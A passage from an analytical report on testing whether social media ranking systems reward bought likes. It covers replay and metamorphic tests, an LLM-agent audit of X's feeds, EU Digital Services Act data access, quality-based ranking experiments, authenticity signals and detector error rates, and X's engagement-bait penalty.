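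The second deletion, of real likes, is necessary because losing any 300 likes can lower a post's position. Suppose a post appeared in the top ten of 1,000 old feeds. Deleting 300 fake likes removes it from 120 of them, and deleting 300 real likes removes it from 150. By this measure, the fake likes did 80% as much as the real ones to keep the post in the top ten. If the ranker had ignored the fake likes, deleting them would have changed nothing.

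A full test requires removing the fake likes from the popularity counts and retraining the model without them. The comparison with real likes requires a separate retraining. Retraining a very large model may be too expensive to do often, but a smaller copy could give an estimate.

A replay can't show how people would have behaved if they had seen different posts. Any real likes a post got through its bought exposure stay in the data, so the test tends to underestimate what the buyer gained.

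The labels are a more serious problem. Suppose the ranker discounts every like that the company's detector flags, and the engineers use the same detector to choose which likes to delete. The ranker will pass the test easily, even if fakes that the detector misses still count in full. To avoid this, the company could buy likes from sellers without telling the people who run the detector which ones it bought. It would then know that those likes were fake whether or not the detector flagged them.

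### Changing the input and checking the output

A ranker is difficult to test like ordinary software because nobody can say what the one correct order for a feed is. Metamorphic testing gets round this by checking how the output changes when the tester changes the input in a known way. In *Metamorphic Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Recommender System* (2024), researchers asked ChatGPT for five recommendations for a user, then repeated the request after multiplying or shifting the user's ratings, or after inserting stray words like "banana" and "grape". These changes don't alter what the user prefers, so the recommendations should stay much the same. A language model's answers also vary by chance, so the method includes a step to control for randomness. Others had already applied metamorphic testing to traditional recommenders.

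A tester could check two rules for authenticity. Adding fake likes to a post should not raise its position, and replacing fake likes with the same number of real ones should raise its score. A ranker that is blind to authenticity breaks the second rule.

The tester has to insert realistic records, with the account ages, timing and earlier likes found in actual purchases of likes. Changing only a label that the ranker never reads can't change the ranking, so it wouldn't show whether the ranker could have detected the purchased likes from the rest of the data. The tester should also check that likes from real people with new accounts still count, since a ranker could pass both rules by ignoring all new accounts.

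Standard accuracy tests don't cover any of this, and in the simulated film recommender they didn't reveal the fake profiles. In *Beyond NDCG*, Chia, Tagliabue and colleagues (2021) released RecList, an open-source tool for testing how recommenders behave in particular situations as well as how accurate they are. They also used it on commercial systems whose inner workings they couldn't see. A platform could add the rules about fake likes to a similar test suite and run it before every release.

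Outsiders could try the same rules on the small model that X released, though the results might not hold for the larger one that ranks people's feeds.

### Audits by AI agents

Outsiders can test a platform by opening accounts on it and recording what it shows them. Researchers call these accounts sock puppets, and have mostly had them scroll passively or follow a simple script. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had a language model run the accounts instead.

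The researchers wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, race, education, home city and political outlook drawn from US census and survey data. They planned 80 accounts for each persona, or 1,120 in all, but many failed X's verification during creation, and the study used 826. The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. Each had eight daily sessions of about ten minutes, half on X's algorithmic For You feed and half on its chronological Following feed. For every post, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide, based on the post's text and the persona, whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

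The main measure is amplification, the percentage by which a kind of content is more common in For You than in Following. The For You column in this table is calculated from the other figures.

| Content | Share of Following | Share of For You | Amplification (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% (9.1 to 19.8) |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% (15.8 to 31.9) |
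| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% (−14.6 to 2.1) |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% (14.4 to 69.7) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% (23.7 to 41.6) |

The averages don't show the large differences between users. Toxic posts were 80.3% more common in For You for left-leaning personas, but no more common for right-leaning ones. For You amplified right-leaning posts for both groups, by 22.3% and 24.5%, while left-leaning posts were 17% less common in For You for right-leaning personas. This comparison is based on only eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas.

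For You also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the figures measure the whole effect of switching feeds, not just the effect of reordering posts. They describe X's system in 2024, before X published a new design.

Morosini and colleagues worried that an agent's actions in one feed could affect the other and make the two more alike. If that kept happening, amplification should have shrunk as the accounts built up a history. For polarising posts, it fell from 48.4% on an account's first day to 32.8% over the first week, then stayed level at 32.3% over the full period. For toxic posts, it barely changed. These results suggest that the bias did not keep growing, but the feeds could still have influenced each other in the first few days before the effect levelled off.

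Another part of the experiment is closer to a test for fake engagement. Within each persona, some accounts differed from the rest only in the age, gender or location that X could observe or infer, while GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same. The average effects of these changes were small, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But 26 of the 252 results for individual personas were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as expected by chance. This suggests that X responded to the signals differently for different users.

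A researcher could use the same method to vary signs of automation. For example, two sets of agents could like the same kinds of posts, one through home internet connections and the other through a data centre. If likes brought posts more exposure only when they came from home connections, the researcher would have found one of the signs the platform uses.

### Whether X took the agents for people

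Agents can stand in for people only if the ranker treats them as people. Morosini and colleagues tried to ensure this by giving the agents home internet addresses, random session times and human-like pauses between actions. Even so, the agents took some action on a post 63% of the time, mostly reading replies, and they liked 5.8% of the posts they saw, while people typically engage with fewer than 1%. The agents followed an author only 13 times in more than 240,000 decisions.

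X could have noticed this pattern and shown the accounts something different from what it shows people. The amplification figures would then describe the feeds of suspected bots. This problem affects comparisons between versions of the same persona less, because X had similar reasons to suspect every version. Researchers could check the overall figures by recruiting real users with similar interests and comparing their feeds with the agents'.

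Agent audits are limited because they work best on platforms that are bad at recognising automated accounts. Even a convincing feed doesn't show that an agent's likes affect what other people see, since a platform could personalise the agent's own feed normally while ignoring its likes when ranking posts for others.

Agents are also poor at measuring how far a particular post spreads. Suppose a platform has 100 million users and shows a post to 800 of them at random. The expected number of viewers among 826 agents would be about 0.007. For the three-group experiment, an outsider would do better to use the view counts the platform gives to authors, if they can subtract the views from fake accounts.

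*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a paper on auditing social media algorithms under European law, cites Mosnar and colleagues, who reported that TikTok audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time. A test of fake likes would need repeating whenever the ranking changed.

### Who can run which test

| Test | Who can run it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups of posts | Outsiders, with few real likes; platforms, with many | Visible counts sway viewers unless the experimenter hides them |
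| Fake likes scored but not displayed | Platforms | Affects real users' feeds |
| Replay of old feeds | Platforms; auditors with access to their systems | Misses fakes that nobody has identified |
| Changed inputs | Platforms and auditors; outsiders only on released models | Leaves out the reactions of real users |
| Automated accounts | Outsiders | Platform may not treat the accounts as people |

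The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders more access to large platforms. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit to the services covered by these rules. The rules take effect four months after the Commission notifies a company, so they will apply to Reddit from about the end of 2026.

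Article 34 of the Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires these platforms to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, including risks to elections and public debate. They must consider how their recommender systems and "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service" affect those risks. A platform would find it hard to do this well without knowing whether fake engagement changes its rankings. But the Act doesn't prescribe a ranking test, and Article 35 lists testing recommender systems only as one measure a platform may take to reduce the risks.

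Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit at the platform's expense. Auditors are entitled to all relevant data and to answers to their questions, and must explain why if they can't check something. The detailed rules, as reproduced by Eurlexa, count "testing performed" as audit evidence, so an auditor could ask a platform to replay old feeds without the fake likes and cite the result in a formal opinion.

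Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, lets the Commission require a platform to explain how its recommender system works and how the company tests it. The Commission could therefore ask whether a company had measured the effect of bought likes. Article 40 also gives researchers two routes to data, described in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. They can ask a platform for data that is already public, or apply to a national regulator for vetted status and access to internal data. Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they need the data.

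Platforms' internal data could be very useful here. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw and reacted to, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of platforms' own experiments. Under the regulation, commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusing a request, though they can justify stricter conditions of access. The regulation took effect on 29 October 2025, according to the Bulgarian regulator CRC.

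Permission to access a platform's data does not include permission to run experiments on it. A researcher could combine an experiment with data access by buying the fake likes first and then requesting the exposure records for those posts. Requesting the records first could alert the platform, because regulators publish an overview of each request they approve, and the platform could then treat the posts differently.

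### What access looks like in practice

Much of this access replaces tools that researchers have lost. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). X now gives researchers free data only in cases that the Digital Services Act covers, according to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026).

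The public-data route has been in force since 2023, but *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites evaluations that found platforms delaying or refusing requests. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes opaque vetting, unexplained rejections and waits of weeks or months. It also cites evidence that the data researchers receive differs from what users see. That would be a serious problem for a ranking test, because researchers could mistake posts missing from the data for posts the platform never showed.

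The route to internal data is newer, and its main difficulty may be that researchers have to justify the specific data they need when they may not know which records a platform keeps. *Puppets or partners?* says the rules leave open which kinds of data platforms must provide, and argues that the rules should explicitly include data on coordination between accounts. Funding is another obstacle. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that funders often want to know that a team has the data before they pay for a project, while teams without funding struggle to get through the application.

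Auditors have broader access, and some challenge the companies that pay them. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. But they also caution that the risk assessments and audits don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe. Child safety dominated this year's documents, though the online marketplace AliExpress wrote that generative AI had made fake reviews harder to tell from real ones. That doesn't show how much the undetected reviews help a product's ranking.

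*Beyond Disinformation* cites earlier research that found it unclear how independent the auditors are. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticizes the first yearly report of the European Board for Digital Services, which brings the national regulators together, for mostly describing existing material. A regulator that wanted comparable results could ask every platform to run the same replay test and publish its relative sensitivity.

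### Ethics and terms of service

Buying fake likes funds the sellers, some of whom use hijacked accounts, as those behind the Turkish trends did. It also takes views from other people's posts, about 100,000 in the worked example, where 251 posts would each gain 400 extra views. The test posts should therefore be harmless, and researchers should buy no more likes than the test requires. Buying likes for a stranger's post would be more realistic than buying them for the researchers' own, but it could mislead the author or get them penalised for likes they never bought.

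Morosini and colleagues limited the harm by having their agents react to posts but never write any. An ethics board granted them an exception, and a law clinic helped them check that their data collection was legal. They cite a 2018 US court decision as allowing researchers to break platforms' terms of service for research. Even under that decision, X could suspend any agent accounts it detected. Publishing details of how the agents avoided detection carries some risk, because sellers of fake likes could use the same methods.

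A platform that tests on its own users doesn't need to evade detection, but it would knowingly promote posts with fake likes to people who hadn't agreed to take part. Replays avoid this because nobody sees the reordered feeds. Morosini and colleagues also suggest that platforms could run agents in a closed copy of the system before releasing a change, or that regulators could use a standard set of agents to check compliance. In a closed copy, engineers could add any number of fake likes without affecting real people, though the audience would again be invented users.

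## What happens when the missing quality is put back

Platforms have ranked on more than engagement for years, and some have published the results. The published tests added qualities that engagement misses, such as whether a post is clickbait or whether viewers thought a video was worth their time, but none added the authenticity of reactions to the score. The results therefore show whether ranking on more than engagement is viable for a platform, but not how well the platform would then resist bought likes.

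### What platforms knew by 2024

Staff at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop generally believed that giving weight to quality scores increases long-term retention, even if it reduces engagement at first. YouTube, for example, lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. In Facebook's two-year test of a feed with fewer quality terms, removing the penalties for clickbait and advertising farms had the largest effect.

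Platforms also survey a random sample of viewers about individual posts, then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop did this. In a 15-day test, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The predictions are rough, though. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

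Pinterest co-wrote the workshop paper and promoted it as a "field guide". It told Social Media Today readers much the same thing as the paper, that clicks fell at first but retention later improved. It gave no figures for retention, so its account adds little to the paper's evidence. Pinterest also lets users state preferences directly, such as the skin tones or hair patterns they want to see first.

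Companies may not add quality even when it would benefit them, because the benefit can be slow to appear. In Facebook's test it took two years. Ravi Iyer, a co-author who used to work at Meta, explained in an interview published by Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that it is hard to persuade a team to accept worse metrics now for a gain that far away.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

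In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using surveys in ranking improves retention. Meta has since published some. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey that asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests. A small model predicts the answers for other viewers, and the ranking promotes or demotes videos accordingly. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also says retention improved, but gives no figure and doesn't say how long the test ran.

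Researchers at Meta instead asked people how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues report a 14-day test of a ranking that used predicted answers to that question. Reports of bad content fell by about 1.4% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large.

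Bakhshi and colleagues also found that answers to the interest question used in the Reels model did not significantly improve predictions of who would return the next day, while answers to their own question raised accuracy from 78% to 83%. This is consistent with the Reels result, because answers to a question can be poor predictors of which users are loyal but good predictors of which of two videos a given user would prefer.

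The short tests probably miss most of any effect on retention. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a second workshop, with staff from 15 platforms. Participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect builds smoothly, a 14-day test would show just over a quarter of it.

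Participants also thought that effects rarely change direction over time. At Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months in 95% of 200 experiments. But changes to content quality were one exception, and the evidence for this includes the same YouTube and Facebook cases. Sigerson and colleagues warn that published work probably overstates how common reversals are, because reversals make better stories.

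Companies choose which of their own experiments to publish, so a test by outsiders is valuable. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Five alternative rankings promoted content such as constructive comments, reliable news and posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. On average, they slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly fewer good experiences. The extension worked only on desktop computers and couldn't change what people chose to post.

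### Five ways to measure authenticity

A platform that wants authenticity in its ranking needs something it can record. There are at least five options, and each can shut out real people:

| Method | What it measures | Whom it may wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Delete suspected fakes | Resemblance to known fake accounts | People with unusual habits, people who share an internet address, owners of hijacked accounts |
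| Weight reactions by account trust | Track record and connections | Newcomers and people with few contacts |
| Cap the influence of new accounts | Account age | Newcomers, and authors whose audience is new |
| Require proof of personhood | Possession of a credential | People without the right documents or phone, or who fear exposure |
| Ask viewers | Opinions of those who answer | People who skip surveys |

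Signals such as account age and verification are only proxies for authenticity. An old account can belong to a seller, and a verified person can sell likes. Once a signal affects the ranking, sellers also have a reason to imitate it. The sellers of Turkish trends seem to have done so with account age, by keeping older accounts in reserve.

### How often a detector is right

Deleting accounts depends on a detector, and even a good detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose it catches 95% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. If $p$ is the share of accounts that are fake, the share of flags that are right is

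$$\frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p+0.01\,(1-p)}$$

Meta estimates that about 4% of its monthly users are false accounts, according to *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026). For a platform with 100,000 accounts, the table compares that rate with a lower one.

| Share fake | Fakes flagged | Real accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3,800 | 960 | 80% |
| 0.5% | 475 | 995 | 32% |

The detector is equally good in both rows, but the second has far fewer fakes to find. Removing fakes from a platform therefore lowers the share of later flags that are right. Suppose the platform with 4% fakes deletes every flagged account, then runs an unrelated detector with the same error rates. There would be 200 fakes left, and 17% of the new flags would be right.

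Even when a flag is too weak to justify deleting an account, it can justify ignoring that account's likes. In the 0.5% case, suppose each fake account gives ten times as many likes as a real one. About 83% of the likes from flagged accounts would then be fake, even though 68% of those accounts belong to real people. The ranking system could ignore those likes without deleting the accounts of the 995 real users who were flagged.

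### Trust weights and caps

Instead of counting each like as one, a platform can count it as a trust score $t_a$ between 0 and 1 for the account $a$ that gave it:

$$\text{weighted likes}=\sum_a t_a$$

Suppose each like is weighted by its account's authenticity score, and real accounts average 0.9 while bought ones average 0.3. Post A's 1,000 real likes then count as 900. Post B's 600 real and 900 bought likes count as 540 + 270 = 810, so A correctly ranks first. But if A's fans average only 0.6 because most are new to the platform, A drops to 600 and ranks below B despite having more real likes.

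A simpler method is to cap the share of likes that can come from new accounts. If accounts less than a month old can supply at most 10% of a post's counted total, and all 900 of B's bought likes come from such accounts, those likes count as about 67. The cap has no effect if the seller uses two-year-old accounts.

Platforms already use similar methods on negative signals. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people report or block posts strategically to push them down, so some platforms cap the effect of these actions. Some have also explored trust scores for users to help identify organised campaigns. Cunningham and colleagues give no results for either method. In *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026) propose combining credibility scores, reputation thresholds and network analysis to find artificial engagement, but they haven't tested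 the combination. In a simulated feed, a credibility penalty worked best with labels that no real platform has.

### Proof of personhood

A personhood credential lets someone prove to a website that they are a person without revealing which person. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set two requirements. An issuer, such as a government, must give each person at most one credential, and the credential must produce a different pseudonym for each website. A site can then recognise a returning user, but sites can't combine their records to track someone across the web, even with the issuer's help.

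Limiting each person to one account addresses the weakness behind Sybil attacks, in which one person runs many accounts. The engagement that NATO StratCom COE bought in 2025 came from 30,011 fake accounts. If every account needed its own person, sellers would have to recruit thousands of people instead of writing a program, and prices would surely rise. The limit applies per issuer, though, so a platform that accepts five issuers might admit the same person five times.

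People can also rent out their credentials. Porcelli notes that this happened on Idena, a network that checked people were human by having them all take a test at the same time. Porcelli's own design builds on the identity wallets that EU countries must offer their residents, and it deliberately lets people have a program browse for them within their quota. A verified person's AI agent could therefore spend all day liking posts, because the design limits how many visitors one person can appear to be but doesn't check whether that person means what they click.

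Requiring a credential would also exclude people. World, which verifies people by scanning their irises, counts about 18 million verified users, so a large platform that required its credential today would shut out nearly everyone. Adler and colleagues also worry that people who don't trust the system's privacy would stop speaking freely.

Platforms have so far chosen narrower checks. X now asks accounts that behave like bots to verify with a selfie video, Face ID or Touch ID, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*. Reddit has announced a similar check for accounts that seem "fishy" and may restrict those that fail, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

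Checking only suspected accounts reduces the base-rate problem, because most real people who are wrongly flagged can clear themselves in seconds. The check is less useful against sellers of fake likes, because a click-farm worker is a real person who can pass it, and passing once doesn't show that a person is behind the account's later likes. Adler and colleagues also urged institutions to reconsider their confidence in selfie checks, because AI can fake them.

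### Asking people directly

Surveys have an advantage over likes, even when respondents are dishonest, because the platform chooses whom to ask. Ninety fake accounts raised the like rate of the post with 10,000 real viewers from 0.6% to 1.5%. Suppose the platform instead asks a random sample of viewers whether the post was worth their time, and half the real viewers and all the fakes would say yes. If everyone in the sample answers, the fakes raise the expected approval rate only from 50% to 50.4%.

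That protection depends on real people answering. If only 2% of real people answer but every fake account does, fakes supply nearly a third of the answers and approval rises to about 66%. Bakhshi and colleagues use age, region and past activity to adjust for people who don't respond, but this wouldn't remove fake respondents.

Bought likes can also regain influence through the model that predicts missing survey answers. The models in both Meta projects take the main ranker's engagement predictions as inputs, so anything that inflates those predictions could also inflate the predicted answers. Training on actual survey answers should limit this, because the model will rely less on likes if they predict those answers poorly.

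### Whether filtering is enough

Engineers could accept all this and still see no need to change what the ranking rewards. A ranker whose inputs distinguish bots from people can learn that bots like a post and people ignore it, and give the post a low score for people. On this view, a company only has to filter the more obvious fakes out of its data, and a good predictor will account for the others.

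Real viewers correct the predictor, but may do so too late. In the example above, suppose the inflated like rate of 1.5% gets the post another 100,000 real views, and 0.6% of those viewers like it. The overall rate falls to 0.68%, close to the true rate, but only after the buyer has received the extra views.

The simulated film recommenders are another reason not to rely on the predictor. One resisted a share of fake profiles that made the other promote the target film, yet the second recommender still predicted real users' choices as accurately as before. A recommender can therefore remain accurate while promoting what somebody paid for.

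Critics of filtering argue that a score that leaves out authenticity still rewards the fake reactions a filter misses. How much this matters depends on prices. In a hypothetical case where a publisher can earn a real reaction for 10 cents or buy a fake one for 2, a filter that removes half the fakes raises the price of each surviving fake to 4 cents. Earning real reactions becomes cheaper only if the filter removes more than 80% of the fakes. No platform in NATO StratCom COE's 2025 test removed that much within four weeks, and X came closest with 57%. However, a platform may leave fake likes on display but ignore them in its ranking.

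The critics expect filters to get worse as AI-run accounts become more like people. Porcelli cites a study in which judges mistook a language model with a humanlike persona for the human 73% of the time, and others in which programs solved the puzzles that websites use to stop bots. These results suggest that old defences are weak, but they concern conversations and puzzles. A platform can also examine months of an account's timing, connections and devices.

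If that evidence fails too, putting authenticity in the score won't help much, because the score would depend on the same evidence as the filter. But a score can make better use of doubtful evidence. A filter has to either keep or remove an account that is 32% likely to be fake, while a score can discount the account's likes a little and adjust the discount as new evidence comes in.

### X's penalty for engagement bait

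Some inauthentic engagement gets past both the filter and the predictor because it comes from real people who behave exactly as predicted. If someone posts "I'll follow everyone who replies", many people will reply to get a follower. The poster has in effect traded follows for replies. An accurate model would predict more replies to the post and rank it higher.

In July 2026, X acted against such posts without announcing any change to the ranking score. Nikita Bier, then its head of product, said that anyone who solicited engagement three or more times would lose their place in the programme that pays creators and have their account referred for suspension. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that X uses its AI system, Grok, to find the offenders. X also improved its detection of copied posts, so views of an edited copy now earn money for the original uploader.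 Bier said X had found 1.5 million stolen posts in that payment cycle.

Withholding a share of revenue could work well against people who post for money, since it removes their reward. It would not deter an account that was never in the programme, or a political operation that wants reach. Suspension would stop those accounts too, if X carries it out. But the code X published the following month still gave a predicted reply ten times the weight of a like, so a successful request for replies could still raise a post's score until X caught the account.
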